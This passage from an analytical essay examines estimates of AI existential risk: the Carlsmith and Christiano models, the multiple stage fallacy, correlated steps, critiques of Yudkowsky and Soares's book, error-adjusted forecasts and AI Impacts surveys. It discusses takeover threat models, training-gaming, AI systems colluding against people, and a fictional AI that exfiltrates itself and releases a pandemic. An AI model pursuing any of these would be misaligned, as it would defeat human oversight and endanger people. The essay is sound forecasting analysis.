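So on average, about 14% of AI labour goes to bad ends. We can't tell from this average how often the bad labour exceeds the good. If the share were 14% in every possible future, the bad might never exceed the good. Grace therefore built a second model with a range of values for each guess, and in 27% of its futures more labour went to bad ends than to good ones. She lowered this to 18% because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way and because people might still own most of the property. Adding other scenarios brought her overall estimate to 19% on the morning of the talk. This was her probability of losing the long-term future to AI, which people might survive.

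The estimate depends heavily on the guess that half of the goals are bad. One argument for a higher figure is that there are vastly more possible goals than good ones. Grace replied that most ways of arranging metal aren't cars, yet factories still make cars. She took more seriously the worry that a system might behave well in training only so that people will keep running it. She said she didn't understand that argument very well and would look into it next.

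Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, mostly added where others multiply. His well-known figure of about 50% for an irreversibly damaged future was 46% in the original, and it is the sum of three outcomes that don't overlap:

- AI takeover, 22%. Of this, 15% is takeover by systems that people build, and 7% is takeover by systems that AI builds later.
- Most people die without a takeover, 9%, for example in a more destructive war.
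- Humanity ruins its future in some other way, 15%, such as a permanent dystopia.

Christiano put the chance that most people die at 20%, which combines the 9% with an 11% chance that a takeover kills them. On these numbers, half of all takeovers leave most people alive. "Most" means more than half of humanity, so even the 20% is not an estimate of extinction. He told readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. The 15% assumes that people try to prevent a takeover, and he would have said 50% if they made no such effort.

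*The Economics of p(doom)* combines adding and multiplying. Let p₁ be the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within the chosen period, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start. If they aren't, p₄ is the chance that nobody can correct them when they later drift or prove mistaken. Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

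Setting all four probabilities at 50%, which the paper calls a radically agnostic position, gives 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Treating the arrival of superintelligence as certain and setting the other three, in order, at 30%, 30% and 50% gives almost the same total. The paper matches sets of inputs like these to the published estimates of Hinton, Amodei and others, but warns that the inputs are its own illustrations, since nobody had asked those people for their four probabilities.

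### More steps, smaller numbers

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He had listed six stages that Trump needed to pass and given each one a 50% chance, for a combined chance of 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

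In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this case to argue against the whole method. He thinks people who multiply stages tend to make three mistakes. They don't adjust their estimates enough when they assume the earlier stages have already happened. They forget that the outcome may be possible without one of the stages. And they avoid assigning very high probabilities, so listing enough stages can make any event look unlikely.

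The last mistake is easy to reproduce. Someone who is never comfortable going above 80% on any step will give an event at most 33% if it is split into five steps, 11% if it is split into ten, and about 1% if it is split into twenty. Even an agnostic who puts 50% on everything will get a result that depends on how the argument is divided. The result is 19% in *The Economics of p(doom)*, 3% with the five factors of Bentham's Bulldog, and under 2% with Carlsmith's six premises.

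It's less clear that Silver's 2% was a bad forecast when he made it. The wiki article *multiple stage fallacy* says a low number may have been fair, since Trump surprised many people. But it seems wrong to give a candidate who had already won four surprising victories only an even chance at each remaining stage. If the last two stages should have had a combined probability of 74%, the first four would have needed a combined probability of about 2% to give a total of 1.6%, and Silver had given them more than 6%.

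Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to. His advice goes too far. A commenter who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Others objected that calling the method a fallacy lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it. They had in mind Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), which Yudkowsky had called ridiculous. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman treated Yudkowsky's list as a description of how to do such modelling badly. He had also made a second version of his model without the steps he thought very likely to succeed.

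Merging steps is an easy way to check whether an estimate of this kind is too low because the argument was split into too many steps. Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original 5.1%. He admitted that this proves little, since he was already used to the longer version. He also pointed out that merging can make an estimate too high, because a short argument may hide several things that all have to go wrong.

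Splitting the question into steps helps when the steps are easier to judge than the whole. The forecasting researchers Goodwin and Wright warned in 1993 that splitting can make estimates worse when the steps are more complicated or less familiar. It is probably easier to judge whether AI will match people at some task by 2070 than whether it will cause extinction, but it may not be easier to judge whether an AI system that has already done $1 trillion of damage would go on to disempower everyone.

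### Listing ways to fail and ways to be saved

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog both treat the loss of humanity's future as conjunctive, meaning that everything on a list must happen for it to occur. Nate Soares calls the risk disjunctive because he thinks any one of several failures would be enough for ruin. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin above 90% within our lifetimes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people in all areas.) He argues that to survive, humanity needs a way to use the first AGI systems that stops anyone from destroying the world, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and an organization that functions well enough to handle both.

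Suppose a person knows nothing about AI and assigns 50% to each condition in an argument. If the argument lists three independent conditions that must all hold for catastrophe to happen, she gets a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. If it lists three for survival instead, she gets a 12.5% chance of survival, and so an 87.5% chance of catastrophe. The difference comes only from how the argument is set up, since she has considered no evidence in either case.

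A forecaster can also add up too many routes to disaster. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* observes that slightly overestimating each of many routes produces a very high total. With ten independent routes at 5% each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 40%. At 10% each, it is 65%. The post adds that people seldom do this calculation openly, and tend to say that the case is disjunctive and leave listeners to imagine a large number.

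Some steps are disjunctive, meaning they could happen in any of several ways. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans because it has many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough. If that's right, a forecaster shouldn't lower the probability of this step because a particular advantage might not appear. But the argument supports only this step, and doesn't show that there are also many ways AI could come to want to harm humans.

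The two kinds of list describe the same future, so a forecaster should be able to write both and get totals that add to 100%. Carlsmith also wrote a positive version, which gives about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Writing both lists would show that Soares and Bentham's Bulldog disagree about what counts as being saved. Bentham's Bulldog treats a shutdown after a near miss as the end of the danger. But if a shutdown only delays the next attempt by ten years, it belongs on Soares's list as one of several things that have to go right and keep going right.

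### Steps that rise and fall together

Bentham's Bulldog remarks that even someone who gives each of five steps an 80% probability should put the probability of doom at only about one in three. That is true if the steps are independent, because 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know what kind of world she lives in. With a probability of two-thirds the world is hard, alignment is difficult, institutions are careless, and each of the five steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance. With a probability of one-third the world is easy, and each step has a 50% chance. Her average for any single step is still

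2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 50% = 80%,

but the chance of all five is

2/3 × 0.95⁵ + 1/3 × 0.50⁵ = 0.516 + 0.010 = 0.526, or about 53%.

Her total rose from 33% to 53%, even though she still gave each step 80% when asked about it separately. Most of the risk comes from the hard world, where the steps nearly always happen together.

She can still multiply the probabilities if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Each step that happens gives her more reason to think the world is hard, which makes the next step more likely. Her conditional probabilities should be 80%, 86%, 90%, 92% and 93%, and their product is 53%. She would be wrong to use 80% for every step. People easily make this mistake because imagining that four things have gone wrong persuades them much less than watching them go wrong, as Silver found with Trump.

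Bentham's Bulldog says that each of his probabilities assumes the other safeguards have failed. His 70% chance of solving alignment therefore has to apply to worlds where ordinary training has already produced a catastrophically misaligned AI. Alignment is harder in those worlds than he expects. He may have allowed for this, but he also gives ordinary training a 70% chance of producing an aligned AI, and using the same number for both makes it look as though he hasn't. If the chance of solving alignment in those worlds were 50%, his estimate of the extinction risk would rise from 2.6% to 4.3%.

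Positive correlation between steps makes it more likely that all of them come true, which raises the estimated risk if the steps lead to catastrophe but lowers it if they are conditions for survival. If survival requires three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, humanity survives in 12.5% of cases. But a competent civilization would probably meet all three and an incompetent one none. If the two kinds of civilization are equally likely, and each condition has a 90% chance in a competent one and a 10% chance in an incompetent one, the chance of survival rises to 36.5%. Correlation is therefore as much a problem for Soares's list as for Carlsmith's.

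Some steps also make later ones less likely. An AI system that caused $1 trillion of damage would frighten governments, which is part of why Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that such damage would lead to disempowerment. Ignoring this effect would make the estimate too high.

### Numbers without a tested theory

All of these errors are avoidable in principle, but Narayanan and Kapoor raise an objection that careful arithmetic can't fix. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they compare this way of estimating with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes says his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. Someone with a reliable model of a situation can deduce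 a probability without counting past cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroids are the only extinction risk whose probability can be estimated from theory, in combination with past observations, because an impact is a purely physical event. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters cannot calculate how often trained systems acquire dangerous goals, or how often a government reacts to a near miss in time. Carlsmith's 40% and 65% are judgements, and so is the product of his six estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that this result looks more scientific than a plain guess even though nobody has validated the method behind it.

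Carlsmith concedes most of this. He describes his numbers as unstable and his premises as too vague for a prediction market, and says readers should hold the exercise "very lightly". He gives numbers because he thinks they communicate better than phrases like "significant risk" and make for "productive disagreement". Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasting as an academic activity.

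Readers can easily test how well the numbers serve that purpose with the next table, which groups the steps of two estimates under common headings. The steps match roughly, and only Carlsmith's estimate has a deadline.

| Stage | Carlsmith, 2021 | Bentham's Bulldog |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds the systems, or has strong reason to | 52% | 90% |
| They turn out dangerously misaligned | 26% | 9% |
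| People fail to stop them | 40% | 32% |
| The outcome counts as a catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Total | 5.1% | 2.6% |

The totals differ by a factor of two, which is close to agreement for this subject. But Carlsmith's total is low partly because he doubted in 2021 that anyone would build such systems by 2070. Without the first row, his estimate is 9.9% and Bentham's Bulldog's is 2.9%, which differ by more than a factor of three. Nearly all of that difference is about alignment, and they hardly disagree about whether people could stop a misaligned system.

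The two could therefore each say what they would expect to see if training produces safe systems and if it doesn't, then look for that evidence while the systems are still weak. The evidence could change the 26% or the 9%, even though it wouldn't provide a theory for deducing the total.

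## Claiming that doom is probable or that it is certain

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of their steps and got single-digit percentages. Yudkowsky and Soares considered much the same steps and concluded that human extinction is close to certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025) quotes the sentence in full and disputes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare.

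### What the book claims

The claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. If governments banned the work, or if researchers found a much better way to control an AI's goals, the claim wouldn't apply, but it wouldn't have been disproved. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates it from two other points in the book: that people may plausibly build superintelligence with something like present methods, and that they should stop until they have better ones.

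Yudkowsky and Soares expect someone to build superintelligent AI eventually, because AI companies are trying to, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics prevents machines from becoming smarter than humans. But they don't say when, so their book supplies only one part of a total estimate, the probability of extinction if superintelligent AI is built.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes the authors as believing that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. This overstates their view, because they want governments to prevent such machines from being built, and they allow that humanity might survive them. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains that the book's title isn't meant to express "complete certitude". It compares the title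 to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a brilliant doctor might still save him. The page still calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

Yudkowsky's current estimate is unclear. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Harms says Yudkowsky now opposes giving such probabilities, partly because his own have been very unstable. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would put about 99% on an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, but warns that Yudkowsky doesn't endorse that figure.

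### Predicting the end without the path

The authors divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples of easy calls. If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water, but the ice will melt.

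Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists hard calls that the authors decline to make: when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will need a new kind of AI, and what steps it would take to outwit and kill people. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says they consider it an easy call that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

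The lottery and the ice cube are easy calls because we know something about all the possible paths at once. We can count the lottery tickets, and thermodynamics tells us where the ice will end up, as does every ice cube anyone has ever put in a drink. For AI, the authors need some other reason to think that nearly all paths end in the same place. They offer a chain of premises:

- Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can read the result and see what the system will do.
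- Training a system to succeed makes it act as if it wants things, in the way that a chess program acts as if it wants to win.
- It will want the wrong things. Evolution favoured people who had children, and people ended up craving ice cream. An AI trained to paint a barn red might end up liking bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks.
- Hardly any of the things it might want are best achieved by keeping people around.
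- It would win a conflict. The authors compare humanity's chances to those of cavalry from 1825 against a modern army.
- Nobody gets a second try. A method of alignment can pass every test on weak systems and then fail on the first one that is strong enough to kill everyone.

A person could accept that AI systems are opaque and have goals without expecting any harm from them. The near-certainty of extinction comes mostly from the later premises. If even one system in ten trained this way cared enough about people to leave them alone, 99% confidence in extinction would be unjustified unless some other system were likely to cause it. That confidence requires training to be very unlikely to produce acceptable goals and the first failure to be fatal.

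Yudkowsky and Soares compare predicting extinction to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, but their premises are not as well established as thermodynamics. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody has a tested theory of how AI systems acquire goals applies to this prediction as much as to Carlsmith's percentages. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to predict how extinction would happen, but they can't be more confident that it will happen than they are in the premises that lead to that conclusion.

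### The premises that others doubt

People who think doom is likely, but not nearly certain, tend to accept the early premises and doubt that the later ones always hold. Christiano, for instance, expected about half of AI takeovers to leave most people alive, so he doubts that an AI with the wrong goals would have no use or regard for humans. Others start near 99% but lower their estimate to about 90% to allow for events that might prevent doom, such as a sudden advance in reading what a model is thinking or a treaty against large training runs. Only the advance in reading models is a reason to doubt the book's claim, because the claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and an effective treaty would stop anyone from building it.

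Bentham's Bulldog thinks catastrophe from misaligned AI is possible but improbable, mainly because he doubts that AI will have the wrong goals. Much of his optimism rests on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. He says this has so far produced models that are mostly nice.

In his reply, Harms calls this the most central disagreement between them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that models such as Anthropic's Claude are aligned now and that the danger is that later ones won't be. Harms thinks that no existing model is aligned, and that they look friendly because they are too weak to do much damage when they go wrong. Human feedback, he argues, rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear. If slaveholders had trained a model this way, it would have learned to defend slavery. (He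 later added a note that Bentham's Bulldog may have meant present alignment methods in general, in which case much of this criticism misses.)

Bentham's Bulldog and Harms both expect weak models to behave well most of the time, so chatbots' usual politeness is little evidence for either view. A better test would be how a model behaves when it has something to gain from misbehaving and believes nobody is watching. Bentham's Bulldog proposes tests of this kind. Harms replies that smarter systems are harder to fool, and that finding a scheming AI isn't the same as knowing how to fix it.

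Bentham's Bulldog and Harms also disagree about whether people would shut AI down after a near miss. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance at 60%. Harms lists five things that would have to happen: an AI does something frightening, people notice, they band together against it, they win, and they then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each had an 80% chance, all five would happen about a third of the time. He thinks governments are more likely to close civilian projects and race each other with their own. Harms had earlier accused Bentham's Bulldog of making disaster look unlikely by multiplying too many steps, and he uses the same method here to make a shutdown look unlikely. This seems deliberate, since he borrows the 80% example from Bentham's Bulldog's review.

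Harms concludes that anyone who puts doom below 5%, given superintelligence, is "either overconfident or uninformed". Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% seems to fall under this, partly because the two writers count different things. Harms includes people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog puts that risk separately at 8%, which brings his total to roughly 10%. Harms would also rather count a ban after a near miss as a case where nobody builds superintelligence. If nobody reacted to near misses, Bentham's Bulldog's own factors would give 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 7.2% for misaligned AI alone. The two do disagree about alignment, but less than their totals suggest.

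Kraus doesn't offer a probability. He thinks the argument depends on three questions that nobody has settled:

- How hard is alignment? The authors compare it to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, all of which can fail in ways that engineers can't undo. Kraus answers that the comparison with evolution is weak, because no engineer was there to pause evolution, check the results and change the test. He also thinks near-future AI could be clever enough to help with alignment research and still safe enough to use.
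- Would a misaligned AI win? The book tells a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus notes that better security would make each of those steps harder, and that a superintelligence might face billions of other capable AI agents. The authors reply that those agents could side with each other against people.
- What happens before superintelligence exists? Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague. Kraus finds this implausible. He also sees no reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one able to kill everyone. Without such a break, researchers could carry methods forward from one generation to the next.

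These questions correspond to the premises about wrong goals, winning and having only one try. Kraus hasn't shown that doom is improbable, because an open question can still have a likely answer. Suppose a reader thinks the bad answer to each question is 80% likely, assuming bad answers to the ones before it. Her estimate of doom is then 0.80³, or about 51%. To reach 99%, she would have to be about 99.7% sure of each bad answer. Kraus's review is therefore a good case against near-certainty but not against doom being probable, and he says himself that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

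Harms objects to judging the book by how sure it makes a reader. He says its thesis is that everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. A thesis can be true even if one short book doesn't prove it. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. That defence is fair, but it also means that a reader can't get to 99% from the book's arguments alone and would have to take the rest on trust.

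### The distance between the claims in odds

Odds are a good way to measure how much evidence each of these positions needs. A person who learns something new should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is twice as probable if doom is coming as if it is not doubles the odds of doom. The table shows how many doublings separate some common estimates.

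| From | To | Odds before | Odds after | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10% | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 9 | 111,111 | 16.8 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 | 81 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99 to 1 | 199 to 1 | 2 | 1.0 |

People who defend high estimates sometimes argue that 90% is not much harder to reach than 10%. New technologies almost never threaten to kill everyone, so a sensible person starts close to zero. Anyone who has moved from there to 10% has already found an argument that outweighs odds of nearly a million to one against, and needs comparatively little more to reach 90%. On this view, it makes no sense to treat 10% as moderate and 90% as fanatical.

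The arithmetic is correct, and the argument shows that a person at 10% is already relying heavily on her own reasoning about AI, but it depends on where she started. If she started from the 0.5% that Laplace's rule gives for 200 harmless technologies, reaching 10% means raising her odds by a factor of only 22, and going from 10% to 90% takes a larger factor. If she started from 20 technologies, at 4.5%, reaching 10% takes a factor of 2.3. Someone who started from the five lost human species is at 86% and needs a factor of only 1.5 to reach 90%. Reason calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, but how extraordinary it is also depends on the choice of reference class.

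People who raise their estimate from one in a million to 10% probably do so, usually, because they decide that one in a million was the wrong starting point, since superintelligence isn't much like inventions such as the sewing machine. It's doubtful that they find evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 111,111. The dissimilarity is a reason to abandon the low starting point, but it isn't strong evidence for doom, and it doesn't supply the further factor of 81 needed to get from 10% to 90%.

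A single argument can raise the odds of doom only so far, because people find some bad arguments convincing too. Suppose someone who puts the probability of doom at 10% hears a case for it. She would certainly find the case convincing if doom were coming, and would find it convincing one time in ten if it weren't. Being convinced should then multiply her odds by 10, which raises her probability to 53%. Hearing the same case from somebody else who read the same book adds almost nothing. To reach 90%, she needs evidence that could have come out differently, such as the results of experiments on how trained systems behave.

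### Trusting the argument

A calculation gives the probability of an event only if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows when it might be wrong. Let c be the chance that the argument is sound. Then

P(doom) = c × P(doom if the argument is sound) + (1 − c) × P(doom if it is unsound)

In one example, a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report was flawed.

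One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often an argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and a paper's argument can be wrong without the paper being retracted. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, studies find errors in roughly 1–2% of drug doses. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found that about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

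*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) makes the same distinction less formally. The confidence inside an argument is the probability that the argument produces, while the confidence outside it is the probability you should accept after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong. Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who calculated that the odds against a living cell forming by chance are 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic was probably right, but it assumed that the proteins in a cell had to come together at random all at once. Biologists don't think life began that way, so the result had no bearing on whether a creator was involved.

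Election forecasts are a more familiar example of the problem. Shortly before the American presidential election of 2016, Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning, or about 95% under a more conservative assumption. FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's site, gave her 60–70%. Her loss doesn't prove the higher forecast wrong, because events with a 1% chance do happen, but it was about 35 times more likely if her chance of winning was 65% than if it was 99%. Both forecasters had many polls and a long record of earlier elections to work from, while people who forecast AI extinction have neither.

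To apply the formula to the book, a reader has to choose c. Ord and colleagues suggest breaking it into the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model built from it fits the case, and the chance that the calculations are correct. Suppose she is 90% sure that the theory is right about how training produces goals and what intelligence can achieve, 90% sure that it applies to the systems companies will actually build, and 99% sure that nobody has slipped up in the reasoning. Then c = 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.80. Suppose also that the argument gives 99% if it is sound, and that she would put doom at 10% if it weren't:

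0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.812, or about 81%

A person who is quite impressed by the book should therefore give doom a much lower probability than the book argues for. Even if a sound argument guaranteed doom, her total would only rise to 82%. On that assumption, she would need c to be above 94% for her total to exceed 95%, and almost 99% for it to exceed 99%. Few people are that sure of any long argument about something that has never happened.

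### The same formula near zero

Ord and colleagues point out that the correction also works in the other direction. An extremely high estimate comes down when you allow for error in the argument, and an extremely low one goes up. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts extinction at 0.01%, is 95% sure that it is sound, and would say 10% if it weren't:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0051, or about 0.5%

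That is about fifty times the estimate from his argument alone, and nearly all of it comes from the one-in-twenty chance that the argument is wrong. If he still puts the probability of extinction at 10% in that case, he would have to be more than 99.999% sure of his argument to keep his overall estimate below one in a million. An estimate of 1% is much easier to defend, since he would need to be only a little over 90% sure.

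Physicists faced this problem when they estimated the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of the collider causing a black-hole disaster at below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may well be correct if the physics is right, but it is far too low as an estimate of the overall risk, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is much greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

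One popular argument for the collider's safety, that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, turned out to have a gap. As Alexander notes, a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might not. Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings closed the gap with a different argument, based on the survival of white dwarf stars.

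A sceptic about AI can object that the 10% is unfair to him because, if his argument failed, he would return to his earlier estimate, which was also close to zero. Alexander allows for cases like this. Someone who gives a lottery player a one-in-a-billion chance of winning doesn't have to raise it because she may have misunderstood the rules, since a misunderstanding is no more likely to favour this player than any other. But she can justify such a low number because she knows how many players there are. The sceptic has no such count, and the reference classes for superintelligence range from under 1% to 86%. He could reasonably use a figure below 10%, but he would have trouble justifying one in a million.

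### Whether uncertainty favours survival

The calculation that gave 81% assumes that doom becomes much less likely if the argument for it fails. Many pessimists reject this. They think that few possible outcomes leave people alive and in charge, and that ignorance doesn't make those outcomes any more likely.

Both sides can agree about how little anyone knows about AI and still disagree about whether it is more like a bank's computer security or an airliner. Suppose the person who runs a bank's computer security believes that thieves could almost certainly break in, and a colleague tells her not to be so confident because she doesn't fully understand the bank's systems. He is right, but customers shouldn't find that reassuring. In contrast, an airline passenger who knows nothing about engines is right to expect to land safely, because engineers have spent decades making flying safe and a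 crash usually takes several failures at once.

Kraus writes that "uncertainty cuts both ways", which is true overall, but which side it favors may depend on the step. On alignment, the pessimists have the better case. If nobody knows what goals training produces, developers who get the right ones will have been partly lucky. It doesn't follow that their chance of success is tiny, for the reason Grace gave with her car factories.

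Uncertainty about who would win a conflict should count at least partly against the AI, which also needs a complicated plan to work in an unpredictable world. Extinction is also a demanding outcome, because every last person has to die. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI wouldn't have to intend it. In the outcome they consider most likely, the AI consumes the Earth for resources and people die as a side effect. Harms adds that people could lose without a war, for instance by being outcompeted or talked into handing over the world. Some of those losses would leave survivors, though.

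Political surprises could raise or lower the risk. A frightening accident might lead to a ban, or it might start the government race that Harms expects. Being unsure which would happen isn't a reason to move an estimate up or down.

General modesty doesn't settle the question either, since the result again depends on how a person divides it. In Harms's example, someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence that year. If she gives the same seemingly cautious estimate for every year of a century, she gives humanity a 37% chance of surviving all of them.

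This dispute is about one number in the formula, the probability of doom if the argument is unsound. The next table shows how that number affects the estimates of two people who are each 80% sure of their own argument. If sound, the pessimist's argument gives a 99% probability of doom, and the optimist's gives 0.1%.

| Probability of doom if the argument is unsound | Pessimist's total | Optimist's total |
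|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, as for 200 past technologies | 79% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 81% | 2% |
| 50%, for someone with no idea | 89% | 10% |
| 90%, if doom is likely anyway | 97% | 18% |

If survival is a narrow target, the pessimist can stay above 95% while admitting a one-in-five chance that his argument is wrong. But the optimist has to take the same possibility seriously, and on the bottom row his estimate is 180 times what his argument gave him. Even if the two agree on a row, they remain far apart, because each is still 80% sure of being right.

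The pessimist needs another argument to justify the bottom row, where doom is likely even if the book is wrong, and that argument could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments are each 80% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is only 4%. If either one would establish a 99% chance of doom, and he would put the chance at 10% if both failed, the overall chance is about 95%. But the book's argument about alien goals and the argument that complicated systems fail by default are not independent. Both depend on a misaligned superintelligence being able to overpower everyone and on people not stopping it in time. If either premise is false, both arguments fail.

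## Gathering estimates from AI researchers and AI models

After working out an estimate alone, a forecaster can compare it with other people's. The longest series of estimates from AI researchers comes from AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led four of its surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

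AI Impacts published the latest figures in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but the researchers gave their answers in December 2024.

### Four rounds

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including the major machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, or about 10%. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

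The table's last column shows when researchers thought there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some rounds have several medians because AI Impacts worded the extinction question in several ways.

| Round | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
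|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5%, 5% and 10% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5%, 5%, 5% and 10% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

The median for the general question doubled between the last two rounds, but opinion moved much less. The mean rose by only two percentage points. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when slightly more than half of them say 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did, across all wordings of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the share was already between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording.

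The median and the mean are easy to confuse. In *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Felton (2024) calls the 2023 median of 5% a mean, although the mean was more than three times as high.

### What the question asked

None of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone. The question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to existential catastrophe. It came in three versions, and each respondent saw one of them at random:

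- Future AI advances cause this outcome at any time. The median in 2023 was 5%.
- Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it at any time. The median was 10%.
- Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years. The median was 5%.

Losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause the outcome, so the control version can't be more probable than the general one. Yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group did. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. (Round numbers exaggerate this gap too, since the share of people who gave at least 10% differed by no more than ten points between versions.)

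In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace concludes from the three medians only that if people put at least 5% on the narrower versions, researchers as a group must put at least 5% on the general one.

She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. The share may be low, because some respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind. A person's estimate for extinction can't exceed their estimate for extinction or disempowerment, so the median for extinction alone is at most 10%. It could be far lower. Christiano, for example, put 46% on an irreversibly damaged future but only 20% on most people dying. At that ratio, 10% would become about 4%, which would still include futures in which many people survive.

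The general question also has no deadline and isn't conditional on anyone building superintelligence. The answer is therefore a total probability over all future time, so expecting powerful AI sooner is not by itself a reason to give a higher one.

### How much non-response could matter

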